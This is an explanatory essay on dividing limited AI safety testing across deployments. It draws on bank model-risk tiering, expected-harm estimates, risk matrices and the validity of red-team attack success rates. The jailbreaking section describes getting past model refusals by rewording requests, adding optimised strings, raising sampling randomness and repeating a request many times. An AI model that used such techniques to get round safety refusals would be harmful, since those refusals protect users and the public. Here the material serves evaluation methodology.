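# One risk ranking or many: how to allocate limited AI safety evaluation across deployments

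## What has to be allocated, and what a risk ranking is

Organisations that build, use or oversee AI systems test them to find out what harm they could do. They rarely have enough testers to look closely at everything, so they have to decide how to divide the testing they can do. A developer may sell one model to thousands of customers, a hospital may run dozens of AI tools from different suppliers, and a government institute has to choose among the year's major releases. One way to choose is to score every system for risk, rank them all in one list and work down from the top. Another is to let each team that runs AI systems decide which of its own to test first. Many arrangements lie between the two.

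Researchers typically evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some assess a company's safety procedures. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, for example by rewording a request until the system no longer refuses it. Monitoring means checking what a system does in live use, with automatic filters or people who read records. It is needed because tests often predict real-world behaviour poorly, researchers told NPR.

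All of this work requires staff time, computing power ("compute") and access to the system, which together make up evaluation effort. Access is easy to overlook. Whatever their skill levels, an outside tester with a few days of ordinary use will learn less than one who can see the company's records as an employee can.

Testing also reduces harm only if someone acts on the findings. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a decision to release.

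### One model, several deployments

It is better to assess the risk of each deployment than of the model as a whole. A deployment is a model in a particular use, with its users, tools, permissions and safeguards, so one model can have many deployments.

Suppose a retailer uses the same language model in two deployments. One drafts letters about refunds, and a clerk reads each letter before sending it. The other issues the refunds itself, through a tool that moves money. Each handles 1,000 requests a day and gets one in a hundred wrong (all figures here are invented). Each bad letter takes up a few minutes of the clerk's time, worth about $2, so ten cost $20 a day. Ten mistaken refunds of $150 cost $1,500 a day. The model, its error rate and any benchmark score are the same in both deployments, but the expected harm is 75 times greater in the second.

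Expected harm here is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, added up over all the kinds of failure and all the requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language models, put the same idea into a formula for the cost of one request:

cost = inference + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ

Inference is the computing cost of producing an answer, pₖ is the probability of failure type k on a request, and Lₖ is the damage that failure causes. Both pₖ and Lₖ depend on the deployment. Abbas and colleagues profile a deployment using factors that are almost all external to the model: the requests it receives, its limits on resources, delay and exposure of private data, the failure probabilities its operator will tolerate, and the human oversight available.

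A change of deployment can alter the kind of harm as well as the amount. *RADE* gives the example of a clinical assistant that runs offline inside a hospital. This protects patients' data, but the assistant may then answer from outdated medical evidence, so the main danger shifts from disclosure to bad advice. The paper relies on argument and illustration, but no experiment is needed to see its central point, which is that averaging minor errors with serious ones hides the difference an operator cares about.

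A deployment is, however, harder to test than a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each widening of scope, from model to system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. Agents (systems that carry out many steps without a human prompt for each) also take longer to check. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking may miss a serious mistake made along the way, so someone or something has to check every step. Although the deployment is the right unit of analysis, each test of one therefore takes more work, and testing was already in short supply.

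### How little evaluation effort there is

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK government, is the best-funded public evaluator for which clear figures exist. It tests leading models before and after release. According to its own page, it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Those staff also do research on subjects from cyber misuse to the resilience of society, so only part of their time can go to testing any one release.

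The £66 million is the figure for 2025/26. The institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (£240 million in total), which is meant to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget measures. The Treasury's announcement does not specify how many years the money covers. Assuming it is spread evenly over four years, it would add £30 million a year, a 50% increase on the planned annual funding.

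The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which also reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two years before it. Members of Congress also cited it in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), when they asked for full funding of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The sum is a ceiling, since the wording in the statement that accompanied the spending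 law is "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*.

Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill that would give the center $20 million a year, but he told a House hearing in July 2026 that the real need would be closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount and withdrawn it because, he said, nobody could yet know the exact requirement. Money alone would not solve the problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the same hearing that people with the skills to test these models can easily earn more in private firms.

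Independent evaluators' resources are harder to measure in money, partly because some of their support comes in kind. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It also acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

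Time is often the tightest limit for these groups. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

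Banks show what a shortage of evaluation capacity looks like when there are many systems to review. In banking, a "model" is any quantitative method that feeds into decisions, from a credit score to a formula for pricing bonds, and most of them are not AI in the current sense. The trade publication Risk.net studied 44 banks in 2026 for its benchmarking series *Model Risk*. Some of the banks' model-risk functions manage only 25 to 74 models. One American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system has between 2,500 and 4,999. If one person took ten working days to review a model, reviewing 2,500 models once would occupy about 114 people for a year.

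The same study found that model-risk teams were taking on a growing AI workload with flat resources, while banks complained of excessive reviews of their lower-risk models. Banks have an obvious interest in fewer reviews, so their complaint deserves somewhat less weight. Still, both findings can be true, because an organisation can have too few reviewers and also waste their time on lower-risk models. A larger budget would fix only the shortage.

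### Three questions inside "one ranking or many"

A risk score is a number meant to express how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. With a single ranking, an organisation orders all its systems on a common scale and uses the order to decide where effort goes. With local prioritisation, each team decides which of its own systems to test first. Choosing between these approaches involves three decisions, which an organisation can make separately.

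The team that runs a deployment knows which tools the deployment can reach and what its users ask of it, but the team usually also wants to launch on time, which is a reason to score the deployment's risk low. A central office or an outside evaluator has less at stake but also knows less about the deployment.

A score of 7 from a hospital's records team may not stand for the same amount of harm as a 7 from its software team. Separate teams can produce comparable scores if they use a well-made scale, and even a single central office can score inconsistently if its form is vague. Some harms may not fit a common scale at all. Abbas and colleagues separate failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from failures that people can only rank by severity, such as a grave clinical mistake. They do not add the two, because a severity score plus a sum of money has no meaningful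 unit. If they are right, giving every deployment a single number implies a judgement about how much money a clinical mistake is worth, even if nobody made that judgement openly.

Finally, whoever decides where the effort goes need not be whoever does the scoring. SecureBio assessed Astra, but OpenAI controlled how many days the assessment could last. Inside a company, teams can score their own deployments on a common scale while a central office decides how to spend the testing budget. Or the central office can draw up the ranking and the teams can treat it as advice.

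These are worth keeping apart because the arguments for them differ. Evidence that a common scale helps people compare systems does not show that headquarters should assign the testers. Evidence that local teams know their systems best is a reason to ask them for information, but it does not settle whether they should also control the budget.

### Rankings, tiers, thresholds and budgets

Four devices turn up in almost any scheme for dividing effort, and people often use the words loosely.

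A risk ranking gives only the order of the systems. Scores of 100, 80 and 50 produce the same ranking as scores of 100, 12 and 11, although the two situations need quite different responses. A ranking also doesn't specify how much testing the top system should get before evaluators move on to the next.

A tier is a band of risk scores that carries a fixed set of required checks. Banks commonly sort their models this way, with the most demanding checks for "Tier 1". Because each tier's checks are fixed, the total work depends on how many systems fall into each tier.

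A threshold is a fixed level of capability or risk. Any deployment that crosses it must be checked, even if forty others rank higher. Abbas and colleagues set limits of this kind on severe failures. The probability of each such failure must stay below a stated value, and usefulness elsewhere cannot make up for a breach.

A budget fixes the total effort available. Tiers and thresholds oblige an organisation to carry out certain evaluations, which may take more effort than the budget allows. The organisation must then find more testers, postpone a launch or break its own rule. A ranking cannot create this conflict because it does not oblige the organisation to evaluate any system on the list.

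### A portfolio of four deployments

A hypothetical company with four deployments makes these arrangements easier to compare. A is a public chat assistant that testers have already examined at length. B is a coding agent with access to production systems, the live software that customers depend on. C summarises medical records, and D is a search tool for the company's staff.

Evaluation effort comes in blocks of 10 evaluator-days. A deployment can use at most four blocks, so full coverage would take sixteen, but the company has six. The table gives each deployment's current expected harm, in arbitrary units, and how much each successive block would reduce it.

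| Deployment | Current expected harm | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public chat assistant | 100 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B: coding agent with production access | 80 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| C: medical summariser | 50 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| D: internal search | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Using one block on A would reduce its expected harm from 100 to 88, and a second would reduce it to 80. The marginal value of the next block is the further reduction it would bring. Marginal value falls or stays the same along every row, because we assume that testers find the easy problems first.

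The ranking by current expected harm is A, B, C, D. Suppose the company also had a tier that required three blocks of testing for every deployment at 50 or above. A, B and C would then need nine blocks in total, three more than the company has.

The example simplifies real life. It assumes that the reductions are known in advance, that the people who run each deployment fix what the testers find, and that harm from a bad medical summary can be measured on the same scale as harm from a broken production system. It also treats the four rows as independent. If all four deployments used the same model, a flaw found in the chat assistant might well appear in the coding agent too, and a block spent on A would then be worth more than its row shows.

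## Building one risk ranking across all systems

Some American banks began sorting their models by risk around 2000, and their procedure needs few changes to work for AI. An organisation lists its systems, decides what counts as one entry, and chooses the features that make an entry risky. Its staff then score each entry on each feature, combine the scores, divide the entries into tiers, and assign checks to each tier. When a system changes, they score it again.

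*Model risk tiering*, by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, describes how banks carry out these steps. The three draw on their own experience as consultants, former bank supervisors and heads of model-risk teams. They ran no survey, so when they write "most firms" they are giving an informed impression. One of them built a scorecard at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, in 2005–6, when the company was restating its accounts and faced a massive effort to validate its models (banks' term for checking that a model works and finding its limits). They mention the scorecard only in a footnote and report no results from it.

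One firm did not sort its models by risk. Its validators checked every model to the same high standard and fell so far behind that the delays held up the business. The model-risk team then tried to cut its workload by excluding all non-statistical models from its rules. This caused serious trouble with regulators, because the firm used some of those models to detect money laundering and run stress tests.

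### Listing the systems and choosing the unit

A system missing from the inventory gets no score and therefore no checks, however good the rest of the procedure is. Kiritz and colleagues describe the case of AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm that concealed a model error. The firm paid $217 million to clients and a $25 million fine, then lost most of the assets it managed. Even so, some firms exclude the models they use to manage clients' money from their model-risk rules.

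A useful inventory entry for an AI system contains more than a name and an owner. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under this framework, a bank may record what a system is and isn't meant to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. By June, examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to three unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

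The organisation must also decide what counts as one entry. Kiritz and colleagues report that most banks give each model a single tier that reflects all its uses. Others treat each combination of model and use as a separate entry. Under the first approach, the retailer whose language model both drafts refund letters and issues refunds would have one entry, and the letters would get the same demanding checks as the refunds. Under the second, each use would have its own score. Kiritz and colleagues suggest matching the entries to the checks, so that a firm that validates each use separately also tiers each use separately.

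For AI, the second approach is usually better because expected harm can differ so much between two uses of the same model. However, it makes the list longer and can hide what the entries have in common. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends assessing risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. Deployments built on one language model share much more than that, so a company that lists them separately should at least record which model each one runs on.

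### Choosing factors and scoring them

Many banks rank model risk using factors borrowed from credit analysis, where a lender estimates the probability that a borrower will default and the loss if that happens. For models, the equivalents are the probability of failure and its impact. In 2011 the Federal Reserve listed four things that raise model risk: greater complexity, more uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, broader use and larger potential impact.

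Impact is the hardest of these to score. Ideally, a bank would know how much damage an error in a model could do, but according to Kiritz and colleagues, experts who try to estimate the worst case often find that the damage is very large, very hard to quantify, or both. Many banks therefore use something they can look up, such as the dollar value of the loans a model covers. This is easier to check but leaves out useful information. AI companies could easily do the same. A company can count a chatbot's users in minutes, and might use that number to measure the harm the chatbot could do to them.

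At banks, the people who run a model usually supply the facts about it by filling in a questionnaire and certifying their answers. A central model-risk team designs the scoring tool, reviews the answers and can override the result. At some banks, the head of that team may move a model up a tier but not down. Some inconsistency remains because respondents tend to read the same question differently, even when it is carefully worded.

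Most banks score with some kind of scorecard. In the sample that Kiritz and colleagues print, four factors add up to 100 points: materiality (the dollar exposure), regulatory exposure, complexity and operations. The operational factor carries 10 points. Half of them depend on whether the model runs on an end-user tool, such as a spreadsheet, and the other half on the number of users, in bands from 1 to 4. A model that runs on such a tool and falls in band 2 for users gets

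(1 × 50% + 2/4 × 50%) × 10 = 7.5 points.

A model needs a total of at least 50 for Tier 2 and at least 80 for Tier 1. One model in the sample scores 59, but the bank uses it for capital stress tests, so an automatic override in the scorecard puts it in Tier 1. Another scores 33, and the model-risk team adds 10 points at its discretion, but 43 is still too low for Tier 2.

A few banks use a decision tree instead. In the example that Kiritz and colleagues reproduce, the first question is whether the model measures risk, price or value. If it doesn't, it goes into the low tier. If it does, the next question is whether the bank uses it for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting. If so, the model goes into the high or moderate tier, depending on the exposure. If not, it goes into the moderate or low tier, again depending on the exposure. A tree like this is easy to follow,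 but yes-or-no questions make only coarse distinctions and tend to put too many models in the higher tiers.

Most banks score inherent risk, meaning the risk before any checks on the model, rather than residual risk, which remains after the checks. Kiritz and colleagues warn that scoring residual risk can create a cycle. A neglected model gets a high score, which brings more checks. The checks lower the score, and the model is neglected again. They would count a check in the score only if the model's tier is unlikely to affect it. By that rule, the retailer could count the clerk whose normal job includes reading every refund letter, but not a second reviewer added because the deployment was in Tier 1.

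### How the combining rule can decide the order

Suppose a company scores two deployments from 1 to 5 on severity, reach and autonomy (how much a system does without a person's approval). It can add or multiply each deployment's three scores.

| Deployment | Severity | Reach | Autonomy | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Chatbot | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 36 |

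The agent ranks first if the company adds each system's scores, but the chatbot ranks first if it multiplies them. Multiplication favours the system with even scores, because one very low score makes the whole product low.

The correct rule depends on what the points mean. If a 4 for reach stands for four times as many people as a 1, and the other scales work the same way, multiplying makes sense because expected harm is a product. If each extra point stands for ten times as much, the company should add. Adding these points is the same as multiplying the quantities they stand for, so the agent's 11 against the chatbot's 10 would make the agent ten times as risky. On many forms, however, a 4 means only "more than a 3", and then neither calculation has a sound basis.

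Other choices can change the order too. If the company adds the scores but counts reach twice, the chatbot leads by 14 to 12. The definition of reach matters even more. The agent scored 1 because only a few engineers use it, but it can break software that every customer relies on. If reach meant the number of people a failure would affect, the agent might score 4. It would then lead 14 to 10 if the company added the scores, counting each once, and 100 to 36 if it multiplied them. A sensible precaution is to calculate the order under several reasonable rules and treat two systems as tied if the rules disagree.

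In the four-deployment portfolio, multiplying ranks the chat assistant above the coding agent, which matches their order by expected harm. But a real company uses a scorecard because it lacks expected-harm figures, so it can't check its ranking this way.

### Setting tiers, attaching checks and scoring again

Once an organisation has total scores, it could rank every system individually, but nearly all banks group their models into tiers instead, typically three or four. A model's tier determines how deeply and how often validators review it, how much documentation its owner must write and how closely it is monitored afterwards.

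As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues suggest that a tier is probably too narrow to be useful if it holds fewer than about 10% of a bank's models, and that a higher tier is probably too broad if it holds more than 30–40%. First attempts at a tiering tool often put too many models at the top. The developers then adjust the weights and boundaries until managers find the results reasonable or, if the bank already has tiers, until the tool roughly reproduces them.

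This makes the bank's judgements more consistent, but it doesn't show that they are right. If everyone at a bank underestimates the risk of some kind of model, a scorecard tuned to match their opinion will repeat the mistake.

Moving a boundary between tiers can change the workload a great deal. Suppose a company has 200 deployments, and each one needs ten evaluator-days in Tier 1, three in Tier 2 and one in Tier 3. With 20% of deployments in the top tier, 30% in the middle and 50% at the bottom, the checks take 680 days. With half at the top and a quarter in each of the others, they take 1,200. A company may therefore be tempted to set the boundary wherever its staff can cope. Kiritz and colleagues see no problem with relative tiers, which compare a model only with others at the same firm. Relative tiers are harder to accept for dangerous AI systems, because a company with an unusually risky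 portfolio would have to place some alarming deployments in Tier 2 just to keep Tier 1 small. Fixed thresholds avoid this but make the workload unpredictable.

Most banks review each model's tier at least once a year, and they expect owners to update their answers when a model or its use changes. Kiritz and colleagues also value stability, because frequent tier changes annoy the people who do the work and weaken their support for the scheme.

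A yearly review of an AI system will often come too late, because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight and a new permission can turn a search tool into an agent. In *CENTRY*, a theoretical proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue that risk changes throughout a system's life and should not be treated as fixed. Their method is elaborate, but a company can apply the same idea by rescoring a deployment whenever its model, tools, permissions or users change.

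### What American regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the guidance American banks had used to build their model-risk systems since 2011. The new guidance, SR 26-2, came out with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

According to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), SR 11-7 applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for each one's size and complexity. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes in SR 26-2.

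Under SR 11-7, banks were to review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 has no fixed interval, and the timing of validation depends on factors such as a model's purpose and how often it changes. If a bank judges a model immaterial, based on its exposure (how much business depends on it) and its purpose, it may do little more than keep the model on record, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The regulators also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

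These changes give banks the freedom they wanted to concentrate on their riskiest models. For AI safety, though, the most important passage is a footnote in which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Banks must choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk-management practices. Other machine-learning models remain covered. The long record of bank tiering therefore comes mostly from models that produce numbers, such as credit scores and prices. It is good evidence about how to run an inventory and a scorecard, but much weaker evidence about which factors predict harm from a language model.

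The OCC partly filled this gap in November with its *Super Intelligence* (2026) framework for examiners, which covers ordinary AI because federal agencies now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists factors behind the framework's four illustrative tiers, including the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether staff can explain its outputs. Real-time credit decisions fall in Tier 1. AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers unprompted fall in Tier 2.

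In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This supports scoring the deployment instead of the model, since technical sophistication is not what puts a system in a high tier. However, the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). Two examiners could reasonably put the same system in different tiers, or agree on the tier but expect different checks.

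### Estimating expected harm step by step

An organisation can also try to estimate harm directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out six steps for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. They break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate, then estimate the harm that would occur with little or no use of AI. Next they pick indicators of what an AI model adds, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard test), and ask experts how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, they combine the estimates into a range for total harm.

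An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 20 criminal groups each try to break into a company five times a year. To succeed, they must get through three stages, with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, where each chance assumes that they passed the stage before. A successful attack does $1 million of damage. Without AI, the expected harm is

20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) × $1 million = $2 million a year.

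If a chatbot's help raises the chance at the last stage from 10% to 30%, expected harm rises to $6 million. The chatbot accounts for $4 million of that.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times and records the spread of results (Monte Carlo simulation). The output can be a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $20 million in damage a year", which two teams can compare without having to agree on what a score of 4 means.

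Murray and colleagues propose using such models to set evaluation priorities, by finding where the uncertainty is largest and where another test would reduce it most. In the invented case, suppose the chance at the last stage with the chatbot's help could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the damage anywhere from $0.8 million to $1.2 million. With the other numbers held at their central values, the total varies from $2 million to $10 million across the first range, but only from $4.8 million to $7.2 million across the second. Testers should therefore find out how much the chatbot helps at the last stage before anyone refines the damage estimate. They could not have learned this from a scorecard, because a score normally comes without a range.

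For every scenario, the method needs estimates of the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each stage and the damage, both with and without AI. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well, so Murray and colleagues have compared language models' answers with those of human experts and are exploring the models as extra estimators. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks and do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market. They also acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check the results against. A precise-looking figure in dollars may therefore rest largely on expert opinion, as a scorecard does, although readers can see each estimate separately and dispute the ones they disagree with.

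Few organisations could make detailed risk estimates for hundreds of deployments. It is more realistic to score every system quickly and save detailed estimates for those near the top of the ranking, or those whose rank depends on the combining rule.

### What coarse ratings lose

The common method that takes the least effort is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of frequency on one side, bands of severity on the other and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found serious mathematical faults in these grids.

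He showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the remaining pairs are tied rather than ranked in the wrong order. If the top band for damage begins at $1 million, for example, equally likely failures costing $2 million and $200 million receive the same rating.

Cox also found that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. This is most likely when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more common failures tend to be milder. The matrix can then be "worse than useless", in his words, because people who follow it do worse than they would by choosing at random. For example, suppose a company calls a failure likely if its chance in a given year is above 50%, and severe if the damage is above 50 units. It rates a deployment "high" if both are true, "medium" if one is, and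 "low" if neither is.

| Deployment | Chance of failure | Damage | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Q | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| R | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

Q has more than twice the expected harm of either of the others, but it gets the lowest rating because it falls just short of both boundaries. AI portfolios could easily look like this. A chatbot makes many minor mistakes, while an agent with dangerous permissions usually has tighter controls, so it rarely fails but does serious harm when it does.

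The inputs are also subjective. Cox notes that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they interpret the categories differently or tolerate different amounts of uncertainty about the consequences.

Kiritz and colleagues would probably accept much of this and still recommend coarse tiers. They want staff to use the tier and ignore the score behind it, because the score looks more exact than it is. Tiers take little effort to assign from information a bank already holds, and they change less often than ranks. A model's owner can see how the bank reached the result and challenge it, and internal auditors can review the process. Kiritz and colleagues add that few decisions about managing model risk would improve much with a finer ranking.

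Cox's results are mathematical, so they show what can go wrong with a matrix but not how often it does in real organisations. Kiritz and colleagues don't compare losses at banks that use coarse ratings with losses at banks that use fine ones. Their defence is most convincing when an organisation has enough staff to complete every check its tiers require, since the order within a tier then hardly matters. It is much less convincing for the company with four deployments, whose top tier would require three more blocks of testing than the company has, because the tier gives no basis for deciding which three to leave out.

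## Checking that scores from different systems can be compared

A company that ranks all its deployments in one list assumes that a higher score means more risk, whichever deployment it came from. But the scores often come from different teams that ran different tests. In AI safety, the score is frequently an attack success rate, the share of red-team attacks judged to have succeeded against a system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often draw conclusions from these rates that the evidence doesn't support.

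### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an example from medicine. In an imaginary trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial, but a doctor wants to know the survival rate among all the patients who might receive the treatment, and can only estimate it from the trial. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Two-year survival on the new treatment and three-year survival on the old one are different estimands, so no competent doctor would compare them, even in an enormous trial. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red-teamers make comparisons like this fairly often.

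To specify the estimand, they ask testers to write a probabilistic threat model with a definition of a successful attack, a distribution of goals (which harmful things attackers ask for, and how often) and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access. In practice, testers replace the full distribution of goals with a limited list of harmful requests. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each answer meets the definition of success.

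Two rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands are quantities it makes sense to compare. The second is measurement validity, which means that each published rate measures its estimand accurately. Together these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a comparison that fails one of them may still be right, but showing that would require other evidence.

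### Counting the best of many attempts

Many published comparisons are incoherent because the testers counted attempts differently. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues compared two ways of "jailbreaking" a model, or getting it to comply with requests it should refuse. Their own method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, while the rival method added an optimised string of characters to each request. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival on one version of Meta's Llama 2 model.

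However, their method generated 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The rival method generated only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the 89% and the 31% measure different things.

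They reran the experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 responses per request under every setting. About 20% of individual attempts succeeded under nearly all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it also gave a small chance to some requests that otherwise had almost none, and a small chance per attempt often leads to at least one success in 49 attempts.

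Repetition alone can do almost as well as an elaborate attack. In another test, on a smaller Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with the model's sampling set to be very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreaking methods, the best method scored 88% against the same model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable.

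A company can make the same mistake with its own deployments. Suppose the team behind the public chat assistant (deployment A in the four-deployment portfolio) tries each harmful request 50 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. The team behind the coding agent (B) tries each request once. Every attempt has a 2% chance of success against A and a 5% chance against B, and the attempts are independent. A's published rate is then

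1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

while B's is 5%.

| Deployment | One attempt per request | Best of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A: public chat assistant | 2% | 64% |
| B: coding agent | 5% | 92% |

B is easier to attack on either measure, yet a list built from the published figures puts A first by a wide margin.

Converting A's 64% back into a single-attempt rate would repair the list only if every request had the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 5% of the requests always work against B and the rest never do. B would then score 5% whether each request is tried once or fifty times. It would be weaker than A against someone who tries once, but stronger against someone who persists. Both orders are correct, so the company has to decide which attacker it is worried about. It also has to keep the result of every attempt on every request, because nobody can recover those results from the final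 rate.

### Errors in the requests and in the judge

Even when two teams count attempts in the same way, their rates may not be comparable, because some of the requests that testers treat as harmful are not. Chu and colleagues' set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and ten requests about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A system that answers the acceptable requests gets a worse score even though the policy allows those answers.

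The judge can introduce a bias even when it is equally accurate on both systems. Let *a* be the true success rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the published rate will be

*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*).

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The published success rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge has a *T* of 76% and an *F* of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. It then misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

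If a company knows *T* and *F* for each system, it can correct the rates by rearranging the formula:

*a* = (published rate − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*).

Both systems then come out at 50%. To find *T* and *F*, people have to label a sample of answers from each system by hand, which uses some of the evaluation effort that the ranking was meant to allocate. Jailbreaking studies rarely report the judge's errors separately for each system.

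In practice, the choice of judge can change which of two models a company ranks first. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack on two of Anthropic's models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Giving every deployment the same test is neither sufficient nor always necessary for comparing their scores. If developers trained one system on the test questions, the test measures something different in that system than in the others. A company that checks for toxic speech in English and French needs different questions in each language, but it can use one definition of toxic speech for both. Similarly, testers of a chat assistant and a coding agent can agree on what counts as a serious failure and what sort of attacker to assume, then write suitable tests for each.

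The paper's six authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems that could look bad in such comparisons. Most of their own experiments used Llama 2, a 2023 model, so the rates are of little use for judging current systems. But their argument doesn't depend on either fact, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Harms without a common unit

Even a perfectly accurate attack success rate measures only how often attacks work. To rank deployments by expected harm, a company also needs to know how often people attack each one and how much damage a successful attack does. The damage may be a loss of privacy in one deployment, a loss of money in another and a contribution to mass casualties in a third.

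Comparing success rates directly across these areas doesn't help, because one set of requests may be much harder than another. It would be like comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject with scores on a graduate exam in another. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if testers draw the requests from what users ask a live system. The rates then show which kind of bad behaviour is more frequent in ordinary use, but not which matters more.

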